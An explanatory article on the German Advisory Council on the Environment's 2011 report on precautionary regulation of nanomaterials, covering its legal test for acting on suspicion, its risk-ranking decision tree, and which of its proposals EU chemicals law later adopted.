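# Germany's 2011 report on precaution for nanomaterials and its use as a model for governing AI and other new technologies

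## The report and the problem it addressed

*Vorsorgestrategien für Nanomaterialien* ("Precautionary strategies for managing nanomaterials"), a 2011 report by the German Advisory Council on the Environment (Sachverständigenrat für Umweltfragen, SRU), discusses how a state may regulate a new technology before anyone has proved it harmful. The report uses nanomaterials, which have structures measured in millionths of a millimetre, as its example, but the council held that the essential findings apply in principle to other technologies.

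The SRU has advised the German government since 1971, though its advice is not binding. It consists of seven university professors from different fields. In 2011 they included the engineer Martin Faulstich, who was chairman, the toxicologist Heidi Foth and the lawyer Christian Calliess. The council issues a broad report on environmental policy every four years and special reports (Sondergutachten) on single subjects in between.

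The council finalised the text in March 2011, after consulting ministries and federal agencies, the chemical industry's association, the companies BASF and Merck, and the environmental organisation BUND. The report therefore reflects the science of early 2011. The council handed it to the environment minister, Norbert Röttgen, on 1 September. Simon (2011) announced a public presentation in Berlin that evening in the invitation *Vorsorgestrategien für Nanomaterialien*, with Foth speaking on the state of knowledge and Calliess on the law. The ministry forwarded the report to the Bundestag, the federal parliament, with a letter of 7 October, and the Bundestag published it on 11 October as paper 17/7332.

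### Nanomaterials and the case for precaution

A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre, and a human hair is about 100,000 nanometres thick. The most common definition of nanomaterials in 2011 covered materials with at least one outer dimension between 1 and 100 nanometres. Not everyone accepted this definition, because there is no clear size at which the special effects begin, and larger clumps of particles can show them too if their inner structure is nanoscale.

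The rubber industry had long used carbon black, and sunscreen makers had long used nanoscale titanium dioxide. In the years before the report, nanomaterials spread into textiles, cleaning products and a wider range of cosmetics, while researchers worked on capsules that carry drugs to diseased organs and on better batteries and solar cells. The SRU took these prospects seriously but noted that the environmental benefits were so far mostly theoretical, and that the few life-cycle comparisons available did not show that nanotechnology generally reduces the burden on the environment.

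The properties that make these materials useful also cause worry. A solid reacts at its surface, and small particles have far more surface for their weight. A sphere's ratio of surface to volume is inversely proportional to its diameter, so a gram of titanium dioxide in spheres 10 nanometres across has a thousand times the surface area of a gram in spheres 10,000 nanometres across. This can make the material more reactive. Electrical conductivity can also change at small sizes. Free nanoparticles move more easily through the body and the environment than larger particles do, and some can cross biological barriers or enter cells.

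For these reasons the SRU argued that regulators should assess a nanomaterial as a new substance and not equate it with its bulk material, the same chemical in larger, conventional particles. This conflicts with a basic assumption of chemicals law, that chemical composition determines what a substance is. For example, a limit set by weight for the bulk material may be too lenient for a nanoscale version that reacts more strongly at the same weight.

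To guide action under such uncertainty, the council used the precautionary principle, under which the state may act against a possible serious harm before science has proved it. The SRU based the principle on Article 20a of the German constitution, Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration of 1992. Article 191 names the principle, while the council derived it from the state's duty under Article 20a to protect the natural foundations of life. The council wanted authorities to weigh opportunities against risks wherever they had scientific grounds for concern, rather than ban every product that might carry a risk.

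### A widening gap

The German Advisory Council on the Environment (SRU) found no scientific proof that nanomaterials, as industry then made and used them, damaged health or the environment. It did not conclude that they were safe, because many had no standard test methods for a full risk assessment. In the council's English press release, Foth called general statements about the risks inappropriate, because some materials raised no concern on current knowledge while others posed potential risks. More than any known danger, the council worried that technical development was outpacing both risk research and regulation, and that the gap was growing.

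Much of this was due to the variety of nanomaterials. Many hundreds of materials and variants already existed, and small changes, such as a different coating, could turn one material into dozens or even hundreds of versions, each with its own possible effects. Toxicologists had no general rules for predicting a nanomaterial's toxicity, so they had to assess each case separately. Prediction was even harder outside the laboratory, where particles clump together to differing degrees and ultraviolet light, temperature, acidity and dissolved salts all affect what happens to them. Researchers had not studied these influences enough to predict a nanomaterial's behaviour from that of the same material in bulk form.

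Existing toxicological test methods were only partly suited to nanomaterials. Many studies appeared, but their results were often hard to interpret, mainly because researchers had not characterised or standardised their samples well enough. Exposure was also hard to measure. To find manufactured particles in soil or river water, chemists have to distinguish a small number of them from many natural ones, and the SRU considered it almost impossible at the time to trace systematically where nanomaterials ended up.

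New tests had to go through the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation whose test guidelines countries use to recognise one another's safety data, and the council expected that to take years. *25 years of research and regulation* (2025) describes an OECD programme that tested 11 types of nanomaterial, partly to find out how well the guidelines fit them and how laboratories should prepare the samples. Those 11 were a small share of the many hundreds of variants, but the programme was valuable because it fixed the methods needed to test the rest.

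Risk research was also short of money. Grobe (2010), in *Responsible Use of Nanotechnologies*, put German federal funding for nanotechnology research at around 400 million euros in 2010. That total included both institutional funding and the ministries' project spending, and about 6.2 per cent of the project spending went to "accompanying social and risk-related research". Because this category included social research, the share for studying toxic effects must have been smaller.

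Finally, authorities did not know which products contained which nanomaterials. The law provided for notification and labelling only for cosmetics, and companies often declined to give details even to researchers who asked. The SRU assumed that people and the environment were exposed to significant amounts of manufactured nanomaterials only in isolated cases, but that exposure would increase as sales grew. It could not give a firmer estimate without an overview of the market, and an authority that learned a material was dangerous would not have known which products to check.

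### How long testing would take

Choi, Ramachandran and Kandlikar (2009), in *The Impact of Toxicity Testing Costs on Nanomaterial Regulation*, tried to quantify the backlog. In the United States, the agencies responsible for gathering toxicity data lacked the budget for it, so the researchers asked whether industry could take on the task instead. According to the news site Nanowerk (2009), they collected data on 329 American nanotechnology firms, including their size and their spending on research and development. The firms' spending on safety testing was not public, so the researchers used hypothetical shares of those research budgets. An earlier Nanowerk summary explained that the duration and cost of testing depended on how strict the tests were and how much of its research budget each firm put into them.

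Testing every nanomaterial then on the market would cost American industry between $249 million and $1.18 billion, and could take as long as 53 years at the investment levels of the time.

The second figure depends more on budgets than on toxicology. If the highest cost and the longest duration belong to the same scenario, the whole industry would be spending about 22 million dollars a year on testing, or less than 70,000 dollars per firm. Doubling that sum would halve the time, if laboratories could keep up. However, the estimate covers only materials already on sale, and testing new ones would take more time. The SRU summarised the study as showing that full testing would take decades at the current split between development and risk research. The order of magnitude is fair, but the wording makes the split sound better known than it was.

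Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, a standing advisory body, had come to a similar conclusion in 2008 by reviewing the scientific literature. The SRU quoted the commission as finding it extremely difficult to judge how safe or dangerous nanomaterials were, because so much about their toxicology and where they end up was completely unknown. The commission also feared that regulators would lack the capacity to cope as more of these materials reached the market. It based its conclusion on the state of the evidence, while the American estimate depends on assumptions about spending, so the two support each other without sharing the same weakness.

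In 2017, six years after the report, *Towards a more effective and efficient governance and regulation of nanomaterials* still described a large gap between the time new nanomaterials take to reach the market and the time a risk assessment takes under REACH, the European Union's main chemicals regulation. Closing that gap would have required more than money. The paper proposed understanding how nanomaterials cause harm, so that toxicologists could predict effects from less data, and developing cheaper and faster tests.

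### Why 2011

The SRU saw an opportunity to act before regulation fell permanently behind. Nanoproducts were multiplying, so the review of the law had to speed up. Research had also begun to show which materials looked problematic, so authorities could set priorities, whereas a few years earlier they could only have treated all nanomaterials alike.

Public opinion was also favourable. Germans had fought bitterly over genetic engineering, but nanotechnology had caused no comparable conflict. In European surveys that Grobe cited, 46 per cent of German respondents thought the benefits of nanotechnologies outweighed the risks, while 29 per cent thought the opposite. The SRU did not expect this goodwill to last on its own. In 2008 the magazine *Der Spiegel* had asked whether nanomaterials might be the asbestos of the future, and environmental and consumer groups were calling for strict precaution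 and a temporary halt to uses close to consumers. The council reasoned that if the public lost confidence, the country could lose the innovations as well.

Germany had also spent several years on a voluntary approach. In 2006 the federal government set up the NanoKommission, a forum in which industry, researchers, ministries, trade unions, churches and environmental and consumer organisations discussed the responsible use of nanomaterials. More than a hundred experts took part in its second phase, from 2009 to 2011, and Calliess was spokesman of its working group on regulation. In 2008 the forum had agreed on five principles for responsible use. Grobe reports that when one of the forum's groups followed up on them, it found that few people knew the principles, even within the industry, and that publications by companies and authorities did not mention applying them.

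This is weaker evidence of carelessness than it first appears, because many firms followed other codes of conduct that may have protected people equally well. Some, including BASF, also committed to the five principles before the group finished its work. But outsiders could not check firms that applied the principles only implicitly. The forum's members agreed on many fundamentals but disagreed about regulation. Some wanted to make public research funding conditional on a binding commitment to the principles, but industry representatives and some ministries rejected this idea. The SRU viewed the dialogue positively overall and wanted it to continue, but noted that it had reached only a fairly small circle of specialists.

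The lack of knowledge about nanomaterials made early action urgent, but it also meant lawmakers lacked the data they would need to set limit values. The SRU conceded that many decisions in environmental law would have to remain case by case for a long time, but it saw enough evidence to name three areas that already gave cause for concern.

The German Advisory Council on the Environment (SRU) saw cause for concern in three areas. The first was the use of nanomaterials in consumer sprays, which can put particles into the air that people breathe. The second was the growing sale of consumer products containing silver nanoparticles, which manufacturers add because silver kills bacteria. The SRU regarded the benefit of the nanoscale ingredient in many such household goods as limited or disputed, so there was less benefit to weigh against possible harm. The third was the production and handling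 of potentially carcinogenic carbon nanomaterials shaped like fibres or tubes. The SRU singled out carbon nanotubes that are very long relative to their thickness, a shape that prompts comparison with asbestos. This concern was primarily for workers, and workplace safety experts in a 2005 European survey had already ranked nanoparticles and ultrafine particles as the most important emerging risk. In all three areas, the SRU used "concern" as a legal term for a well-founded initial suspicion that is short of proof but entitles the state to act.

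## When the state may act before harm is proved

German safety law sorts possible harms into three zones. A danger (Gefahr) exists when known circumstances make harm to something the law protects, such as health or property, sufficiently probable. The state must then act. A risk (Risiko) exists when harm is possible but nobody has shown it to be sufficiently probable, and the state may then act. The concern that the Sachverständigenrat für Umweltfragen (SRU) saw in these three areas falls in this zone. A residual risk (Restrisiko) is a possibility of harm so uncertain or so small that society has to accept it.

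The concept of danger comes from police law. The more narrowly the law defines it, the less the state can interfere with citizens and businesses. A grave harm can count as a danger at a lower probability, but a mere possibility of harm never does. An authority that wants to act earlier needs a statute that allows it, and the precautionary principle justifies such statutes.

The boundaries between the zones are less clear than this suggests. The SRU wrote in one passage that the state may intervene against a residual risk but cannot be forced to, and in another that such intervention is unfounded. The line between what the state may do and what it must do is not fixed either. The constitution obliges the state to protect life and health, and the SRU held that plausible scientific indications of harm can trigger this duty even before a danger exists. Legislatures still have wide discretion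 over how to fulfil it.

### Abstract concern

German courts worked out in stages how much evidence precaution requires. In a case about an oil-fired heating plant in Mannheim, the Federal Administrative Court required concrete indications that raised a suspicion of danger. In its 1985 judgment on a planned nuclear power station at Wyhl, the court went further and held that authorities also had to consider harms they could not exclude only because science could neither confirm nor deny the causal links involved. Authorities could not rely on engineering experience alone and had to consider safeguards even when the only basis for them was theoretical calculation. A later judgment held that speculation without scientifically plausible grounds was not enough to justify precaution.

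The SRU based its threshold for precautionary action on these rulings. The suspicion behind an abstract concern (abstrakte Besorgnis) may be purely theoretical, but it must have scientifically plausible grounds. A stricter test would make precaution no different from the prevention of dangers, while a looser one would let the state act on vague fears. The council considered such "Vorsorge ins Blaue hinein", or precaution on a mere hunch, incompatible with the rule of law. As in the law of dangers, the graver the possible harm, the less probability the state has to show. A suspicion of lung cancer would thus justify action on thinner evidence than a suspicion of a passing skin rash.

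The legal support for this trigger is uneven. Wyhl concerned nuclear law. The council extended that reasoning to chemicals and products by relying on what it considered the majority view among legal scholars, and often on a 2001 book by Calliess, one of its own members. A 2010 Federal Constitutional Court judgment on genetic engineering provides stronger support, because it allowed the legislature to assume a basic risk without empirical proof. The council also cited a criminal case about toxic wood preservatives, in which the Federal Court of Justice let judges rely on disputed science. But those judges still had to establish beyond doubt that the preservative had contributed to the harm, so the case provides little support for acting on suspicion.

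The trigger for state action was not unique to Germany. In *Taking a precautionary approach to nanotechnology*, O'Mathúna counts reasonable grounds for concern and a proportionate response among the central features of the precautionary principle.

The definition lacks a clear lower boundary. The SRU conceded that it is hard to tell the plausible from the speculative, and it offered no general measure. This matters less because the principle is addressed first to the legislature. An official cannot restrict a product by citing precaution in general. Parliament has to write the trigger into a statute, and companies can then challenge its application in court.

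### Scientific findings and political judgement

Before acting on an abstract concern, the state has to determine the risk and then evaluate it, as the article *Kleine Teilchen, große Sorgen* pointed out when the report appeared. The council assigned these two tasks to different people.

Risk determination (Risikoermittlung) is the scientific task of finding out what harm is possible and how strong the evidence is. The state must use every available source of knowledge, because precaution does not excuse it from investigating what it could find out. It must also consider minority opinions among experts. The SRU cited a 1998 ruling by the appeal body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) that a precautionary measure need not follow the majority view.

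Risk evaluation (Risikobewertung) is the political task of deciding whether society should accept a risk. Toxicologists can estimate how many people a given dose would harm, but they cannot say how much harm is acceptable. The council wanted constitutionally accountable bodies to decide this, with scientists as advisers. It wanted these bodies to compare the risk with the benefits, the alternatives and the cost of intervening, and to consider matters that technical assessments leave out, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether it is fairly distributed.

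In practice, expert committees often make these decisions, sometimes because the legislature wants them to. These committees have proven methods and are less exposed to political bargaining. But the council worried that they had weak democratic legitimacy, lacked transparency and could be captured by the regulated industry.

The separation is hardest to maintain when little is known, which is also when precaution matters most, because the choice of which effects to study and which assumptions to make can largely determine the result. The SRU acknowledged this but concluded that it made the separation more important. Decision-makers should publish the whole range of defensible assessments, from optimistic to pessimistic, and should never present a well-founded suspicion as established fact to get a measure through. This is a good rule for honest government, but a committee's assumptions can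 still settle much of the political question in advance.

### The reversal of the burden of proof

Sometimes an investigation produces no answer, because the research does not exist yet or the arguments balance. Lawyers call this a *non liquet* ("it is not clear"), and a legal rule must then determine who bears the consequences. Under the traditional rules for dangers, an activity counts as harmless until someone proves otherwise. The SRU illustrated the weakness of this rule with the German dispute over electromagnetic fields. Most courts and legal scholars treated the emissions as harmless because there was no firm evidence of harm, while experts complained that the necessary research was missing.

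The philosopher Hans Jonas had called in 1979 for a general reversal of the burden of proof for new technologies. The council rejected this. Nobody can prove that a product will never cause harm, and a law that demanded such proof would block useful innovations and violate basic rights. The council proposed a rebuttable presumption of hazard (widerlegbare Gefährlichkeitsvermutung) instead, which works as follows:

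1. The state presents facts that give well-founded indications of a risk, or shows that the available methods cannot resolve the uncertainty.
2. The law then presumes that the product is hazardous.
3. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption with facts that make it reasonably probable that no harm will occur. How probable depends on how serious the harm could be.
4. If the manufacturer succeeds, it must be able to sell the product.

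Neither side therefore has to prove its case completely. The council placed the second burden on the manufacturer mainly because the manufacturer exposes the public to the risk and knows most about its own product. The rule also gives companies an incentive to study safety while they develop a product. The state could hardly keep up if it had to run its own research alongside every company's development work.

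Under the proposal, a company could rebut the presumption only if suitable tests existed, and for many nanomaterials they did not. A safe product could then stay off the market because nobody knew how to test it. To address this, the council proposed provisional approvals, subject to review, until test methods became available.

The other weak point is in the first step, where the SRU allows the state to act on either an abstract concern or a *non liquet*. Taken literally, this would let pure ignorance trigger the presumption and would greatly weaken the ban on acting on a hunch. A later chapter describes a *non liquet* more narrowly, as a conflict between scientific statements about whether a material is hazardous. On that reading, at least some scientists must have grounds for suspicion, which fits the rest of the test much better.

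### Proportionality and the limits of the law

Even when a concern is justified, the principle of proportionality limits what the state may do. A measure must serve its purpose, go no further than necessary and impose a burden that is reasonable given what it achieves.

Companies can invoke the constitutional freedom of occupation, which covers production and trade secrets, so even a duty to label products or disclose information needs a justification. The guarantee of property protects existing businesses and plants. The state has more freedom to regulate how people carry on an occupation than to restrict who may enter it. The constitution also sets a lower limit on regulation, since the state must protect life and health adequately.

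European Union law also protects the free movement of goods. Environmental rules usually restrict it, but the European Court of Justice accepts them if they are proportionate. According to the SRU, the court reviews interference with companies' fundamental rights rather leniently and objects only to clearly disproportionate measures.

World trade law could be a harder obstacle. The council read the health exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade as requiring clear proof of the danger, the causal chain and the expected damage, so precaution alone would not be enough. A ban that German and European courts accepted could still fail before the WTO unless a more specific agreement applied, such as the one on food safety and animal and plant health.

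### The decision tree

An authority that faces hundreds of poorly studied materials needs a way to decide which to examine first. The SRU proposed a decision tree that uses properties a developer already knows or can measure easily. It ranks materials only by the additional concern that comes from their nanoscale form. Conventional methods still have to assess the ordinary toxicity of the substance. An unknown answer counts as a "yes", which in the opening questions means more concern.

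**Does the material have a nanoscale structure in two or three dimensions?** The council meant particles and fibres up to a few hundred nanometres across. It noted that the Swiss authorities used a transitional class from 100 to 500 nanometres because the size limit was uncertain.

**Is it poorly soluble in water and body fluids?** Particles that dissolve lose their nanoscale properties and then act like the dissolved bulk material. If the answer is no, the assessment ends, so the council urged particular care in setting the threshold for solubility.

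**Does the particle persist in the body or the environment?** The longer it lasts, the further it can travel and the more time it has to cause harm.

**Is it designed as an active ingredient, or is it highly reactive in cells?** The leading theory at the time was that inhaled particles do much of their damage by producing oxygen radicals, which attack DNA, proteins and cell membranes. Warning signs include metals on the surface, defects in the crystal structure, activation by light and the release of ions. The council also listed fibres longer than 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) or with an unusual ratio of length to diameter. A material that meets the three earlier criteria and has one of these features is of high concern.

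**Can it cross barriers in the body?** The council suspected that most free nanoparticles could cross important barriers, including the lining of the air sacs in the lungs and the barrier between the blood and the brain. It thought that evidence that particles pass into the blood could justify special precautions or further tests.

A nanomaterial's ranking can drop to medium if it has a coating that stays on and makes it less reactive, or if it quickly forms large clumps that do not break up again.

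A long, rigid carbon nanotube shows how the tree works. It is nanoscale in two dimensions, poorly soluble and persistent. If it is 50 nanometres thick and more than 5 micrometres long, its length is over a hundred times its diameter, so it ranks as a high concern on shape alone. The metal impurities that nanotubes often contain add to the concern. Shape matters because scavenger cells in the lungs, which normally engulf particles and help to remove them, cannot fully engulf a long fibre. Their failed attempts cause inflammation that can contribute to tumours. A coating that made the surface less reactive would not change this. The tree has no question about stiffness, so a long but flexible tube would get the same ranking.

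A silver nanoparticle gets the same result for different reasons. It is nanoscale and dissolves poorly, but it releases silver ions, which make it toxic. The council treated silver as a special case of a poorly soluble material, so the assessment continues past the second question. It would end there if the assessor mistook the release of ions for ordinary solubility. If it is uncertain whether the particle persists, the assessor answers "yes". Silver counts as an active ingredient because it is used against bacteria, and the release of ions is a further warning sign. A durable coating could lower the ranking, but one that held back the ions would defeat the purpose of adding silver.

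Each differently coated variant of a nanomaterial needs a separate assessment using the decision tree, a difficulty that Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) also pointed out in *Nanomaterialien* (2012).

The rule for missing answers protects the public from gaps in the data and rewards companies that fill them. But it also means that a barely studied nanomaterial can rank as a high concern without specific evidence against it, and the SRU treated a high ranking as a high level of concern in the legal sense. One defence is that small size and persistence are themselves plausible grounds for suspicion. This is a reasonable argument for requiring more data, but a much weaker one for a ban.

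### From concern to a decision

The council intended the ranking to inform the choice of measure without dictating it. A material can harm people or the environment only if they come into contact with it, so a separate decision tree covers exposure: how much of the material companies produce, whether it escapes during production, whether consumers use it, and whether it is firmly embedded in the product. The results of both trees then enter a four-step process. Scientists first classify the material or product as low, medium or high concern. Political decision-makers weigh this concern against the benefits and choose an aim. They then select a type of instrument and finally work out its details.

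| Level of concern | Aims the state may pursue | Possible instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No regulation, or better information | Guidelines, voluntary commitments |
| Medium | Better information and traceability, consumer choice, restrictions | Registration, product register, labelling, limited approval |
| High | Any of the above, or a ban | Any of the above, refusal of approval |

The classes overlap on purpose. A high concern permits a ban but does not require one, and a medium concern can justify restrictions. The SRU argued that deriving measures automatically from scientific criteria would only hide the value judgements behind them. As a result of this flexibility, two governments could apply the model correctly to the same material and reach very different decisions.

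The examples show that regulators have discretion in weighing a product's benefits and in choosing where to intervene. The council doubted that silver in household goods had much benefit, which counts in favour of restrictions. It even considered requiring manufacturers to demonstrate a product's added value in specific cases, but warned that this would be a serious intervention in a market economy. Long nanotubes were mainly a concern for workers, so a regulator could concentrate on production sites and leave products that hold the tubes firmly in plastic on the market, provided that it also examined wear and disposal.

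Every decision is provisional. Authorities and legislatures must review it as knowledge improves and relax it if the concern proves unfounded. German constitutional law allows experimental legislation, in which the legislature starts with rough rules and refines them later, but this comes with a duty to support research and correct mistakes.

### Sunstein's objection

In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid both action and inaction, because regulation creates risks of its own. Keeping a new drug off the market, for example, protects patients from unknown side effects but leaves others without treatment. In his view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the rest.

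The SRU's version largely escapes the charge of contradiction because, in the zone of risk, it permits the state to act without forbidding either choice. The evaluation must also include a technology's benefits and the consequences of doing nothing, as Article 191 of the EU treaty requires for environmental policy. The SRU asked for comparisons between different risks, and between the costs and benefits of a restriction. It considered an exclusive focus on harm inappropriate for precaution, and counted the potential to reduce pollution or save raw materials in a technology's favour.

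This answer leaves open how a government should strike the balance. The council admitted that there was no established procedure for the overall assessment and no reliable method for calculating environmental damage. Its rules also treat the two sides unequally. For example, when engineers release iron nanoparticles into contaminated soil to clean it, the exposure is high because the release is deliberate, and any gap in the data about the particles counts against them. No such presumption applies to the harm that the contamination will do if it stays in the ground. The council also held that known risks should generally count for less than new and unfamiliar ones, which again favours leaving things as they are.

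Some of this inequality is justified, because a company can test its particles before it sells them and some damage is irreversible. But if the existing harm is serious, a government that follows the test has to investigate that harm as thoroughly as the new risk, or it will make the mistake Sunstein described.

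## The proposed rules and what became law

The SRU compared the law as it stood in 2011 with its own test for precaution and found that rules written for conventional chemicals often failed to cover nanomaterials. It also found that in many areas authorities lacked the power to act on an abstract concern about any substance, nanoscale or not. Lawmakers have since closed many of the gaps for nanomaterials, but they have done much less to let authorities act on abstract concerns.

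Most of the relevant law is European, so the outcome depended largely on the EU institutions. In 2012, a year after the report, the European Commission published its second review of the law on nanomaterials, *Zweite Überprüfung der Rechtsvorschriften zu Nanomaterialien*. The Commission was responding to the European Parliament and the member states, whose requests overlapped with the SRU's proposals. It concluded that nanomaterials are like ordinary chemicals in that some are toxic and others are not. It considered REACH the best possible framework for managing their risks but wanted REACH to include more specific requirements.

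The report's influence is easiest to document in the German opposition. In the Green group's Bundestag motion *Nanotechnologie*, Maisch, Steiner and colleagues (2012) cited the SRU on liability, labelling, a product register and the size limit for nanomaterials. They also asked for provisional approvals in nearly the same words as the SRU. They went further than the SRU by demanding a temporary halt to new consumer products that could release insufficiently assessed nanoparticles.

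### Which materials count

The SRU wanted one broad definition of nanomaterials with an upper limit of 300 nanometres. The limit applied to single grains, called primary particles, while clumps of these particles counted whatever their size. Individual laws could use a narrower definition where that made sense.

For REACH, the council proposed a more detailed definition. A manufactured substance would count as a nanomaterial if at least one external dimension was no larger than 300 nanometres, or if it had more than 20 square metres of surface per cubic centimetre. The two thresholds match for spheres, whose surface-to-volume ratio is 6 divided by the diameter, or 20 square metres per cubic centimetre at 300 nanometres and 60 at 100 nanometres. Companies would have the heavier duties for materials up to 100 nanometres. For those between 100 and 300 nanometres, they would supply simpler data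 so that authorities could monitor the materials. The council suggested that 1 per cent of the particles, by number, should be enough to bring a material under the definition, a threshold it took from a Commission proposal.

The definition the Commission adopted in October 2011 was much narrower. It covers materials in which at least 50 per cent of the particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres. The Commission allowed a lower threshold in special cases, such as when there were health concerns.

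The 50 per cent rule is stricter than it sounds because it is based on the number of particles, not their mass. A powder with equal numbers of spheres 50 and 500 nanometres across qualifies as a nanomaterial, even though the small spheres make up only about 0.1 per cent of its mass. A powder of 200-nanometre particles does not qualify, nor does one with 45 per cent of its particles below 100 nanometres. Maisch and colleagues objected that particles above 100 nanometres can also have fundamentally altered properties, and noted that the Federal Environment Agency and BUND shared the SRU's preference for a 300-nanometre limit.

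The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 10 June 2022 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022) applies to solid particles and keeps the 50 per cent threshold and the range of 1 to 100 nanometres, according to the text reproduced by the regulatory news service Chemycal. The French health and safety agency ANSES (2023) called the new version too restrictive and warned that it could weaken the protection of health and the environment. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) noted that the REACH regulation was still using the 2011 definition.

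### Registration under REACH

Companies must register a substance under REACH if they make or import at least one tonne of it a year. The data requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes, and a chemical safety report is required from 10 tonnes.

Titanium dioxide shows how nanomaterials could escape these rules. Companies sell it both as a conventional pigment and in nanoscale form, and REACH treated the two as one substance. A company that made 995 tonnes of pigment and 5 tonnes of the nanoscale form had to add the amounts together, which put it in the highest tier. But no provision expressly required it to test the nanoscale particles. A company that made only 5 tonnes of the nanoscale form did not have to write a safety report. The transition periods for substances that had long been on the market also applied to their nanoscale versions, so the SRU expected many registrations only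 in 2018.

Even above 10 tonnes, a company had to assess exposure only if the substance was already classified as hazardous or met criteria for persistence and accumulation. This was circular for poorly studied nanomaterials, because nobody had the data to classify them.

The German chemical industry association and the European Commission held that a joint dossier had to include all available information on the nanoscale form. The SRU replied that both were deriving this duty from a general clause, and that REACH did not specify which data companies had to produce. The Commission's own review supported the SRU's criticism. By February 2012, companies had marked "nanomaterial" as a form of the substance in only 7 registrations. Many dossiers for substances known to exist in nanoscale form did not make clear which forms they covered.

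The council proposed the following changes:

- REACH would treat nanomaterials as separate substances, each with its own dossier, and the transition periods and exemptions for old substances would not apply to them.
- The tonnage thresholds would be lower for nanomaterials, although the council did not say by how much.
- Companies would supply a basic data set for any amount, even below one tonne. Up to 100 nanometres, it would cover size distribution, solubility, persistence in the body, uptake and distribution, and both acute and chronic toxicity.
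- A full safety assessment would follow whenever the decision tree raised an initial suspicion, even if the material had no hazard classification.

The Commission rejected the changes to the thresholds and to the trigger for safety assessments. It argued that companies made most of the nanomaterials under discussion in amounts of at least a tonne. It also argued that those made in smaller amounts were mostly used as catalysts or embedded in other materials, so consumers and the environment would have little contact with them. This is a reasonable point about catalysts, but a threshold in tonnes does not distinguish a sealed catalyst from a consumer spray. However, the council's data set would have been expensive. Requiring chronic toxicity tests for every material, however little a company made, would have added to a backlog that the council already considered unmanageable. The council therefore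 allowed companies to group similar nanomaterials and apply findings from one to another.

### The nanoform rules of 2020

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/1881* (2018), which has applied since 1 January 2020, considerably narrowed the gap for titanium dioxide. It introduced the term nanoform for a nanoscale form of a registered substance. A substance can have several nanoforms, which differ in particle size, surface treatment, shape or surface area.

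A company can still register titanium dioxide once, but it must now describe the nanoforms it makes and show that each is safe. It may combine similar nanoforms into a set if it can justify assessing them together. To rely on data from the pigment, it needs a scientific justification, and a similar molecular structure is not enough on its own.

The testing requirements also changed. Companies normally have to study acute toxicity by inhalation instead of by mouth, unless people are unlikely to inhale the nanoform. They also have to consider how quickly particles dissolve in biological and environmental media. They cannot skip certain tests on aquatic organisms just because a nanoform is insoluble in water.

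The rules for small volumes partly resemble the SRU's decision tree. Between 1 and 10 tonnes, REACH does not require the full set of basic tests for some long-marketed substances. This exemption no longer covers insoluble nanoforms with widely dispersed uses, for example in consumer products. The Commission explained that tools for predicting toxicity could not yet identify the priorities, so it used insolubility as a proxy for possible toxic effects. The SRU had used poor solubility in a similar way. But the regulation's introductory clauses refer to the Commission's own review, impact assessment and definition, and do not mention the SRU.

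The new rules thus did much of what the council wanted separate dossiers to do, but without creating such dossiers. They did not lower the tonnage thresholds or require basic data below one tonne.

The SRU also wanted publicly funded risk research to fill the gaps that registration would leave. It called for a significantly larger share of public nanotechnology funding to go to this research, and Maisch and colleagues proposed a minimum of 10 per cent.

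### Bans on suspicion

REACH controls dangerous substances mainly through authorisation and restriction. Authorisation requires companies to get permission to use a listed substance, while restriction bans or limits particular uses. The SRU criticised both because authorities had to show that a substance was hazardous before they could act.

The council proposed a new clause in Article 57, which sets out the grounds for authorisation, to cover substances that might have serious effects on health or the environment. Applicants would then have to rebut a presumption of hazard. Restrictions and bans would be possible as soon as authorities had established an abstract concern. The council opposed an earlier proposal by the European Parliament's environment committee to require authorisation for all nanomaterials, because science did not justify suspecting them all.

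The nanoform regulation changed only annexes on data and safety assessment, so it left the grounds for authorisation and restriction unchanged. The Commission announced a wider revision of REACH in its 2020 chemicals strategy but had not presented a proposal by the end of 2025.

### Labels and a product register

The SRU proposed adding the word "nano" after the ingredient's name wherever the law already required a list of ingredients. It wanted new labelling duties only for products that release nanomaterials or use them for particular effects, such as killing bacteria. Companies would report all other products containing manufactured nanomaterials to a register, part of which would be public.

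EU law now comes close to the labelling proposals. Food makers have had to label nanoscale ingredients since December 2014, and similar rules apply to cosmetics and biocides (products that kill or control harmful organisms). If a sock is advertised as antibacterial because of its nanosilver, the maker has to name the nanomaterial on the label. The EU adopted the cosmetics rule in 2009, so it cannot have come from the 2011 report.

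The register had less success. In 2012, the European Commission saw no risks that would justify collecting information on all products containing nanomaterials. It planned to create a website linking to existing sources and to study further options. As a result, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) opened the European Union Observatory for Nanomaterials in 2017. The observatory makes existing information easier to find but does not require companies to report anything new.

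Since 2013, France has required companies to declare each year the nanoscale substances they make, import or distribute in amounts of at least 100 grams. The French parliament created the legal basis in 2010, before the SRU published its report. The French threshold is ten thousand times lower than the one-tonne threshold in REACH, so the system can cover many materials that REACH does not. But it mainly tracks substances along the supply chain and does not list every finished consumer product.

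As a result, neither the observatory nor the French system fully meets one of the SRU's aims for the register, which was to let authorities trace affected products quickly.

### Approval of products

For products that already needed approval, the SRU wanted each nanomaterial to go through its own approval procedure. Authorities would approve it only if the applicant had shown that its use was safe and if laboratories could detect it in the product.

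Several EU laws now require nanomaterials to be assessed separately. Under the 2012 biocides regulation, approval of an active substance does not cover its nanoscale form unless that form is explicitly included. Since 2018, foods consisting of engineered nanomaterials have needed approval as novel foods. Nanoscale titanium dioxide has its own entry in the list of ultraviolet filters permitted in cosmetics, according to *Substances set by Regulation (EU) 2019/1857* from the unofficial index CosIng Checker.

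Approval systems have also allowed the EU to act on suspicion. In 2021, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it could no longer consider titanium dioxide safe as a food additive, because it could not rule out damage to genetic material. The Commission withdrew the approval in January 2022. Fewer than half of the additive's particles were below 100 nanometres, so it did not meet the usual definition of a nanomaterial. EFSA still used its nanomaterial methods to assess the small particles, which supports the SRU's warning against a narrow definition. The decision was contestable, since an expert committee of the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization saw no need for a numerical limit on intake in 2023.

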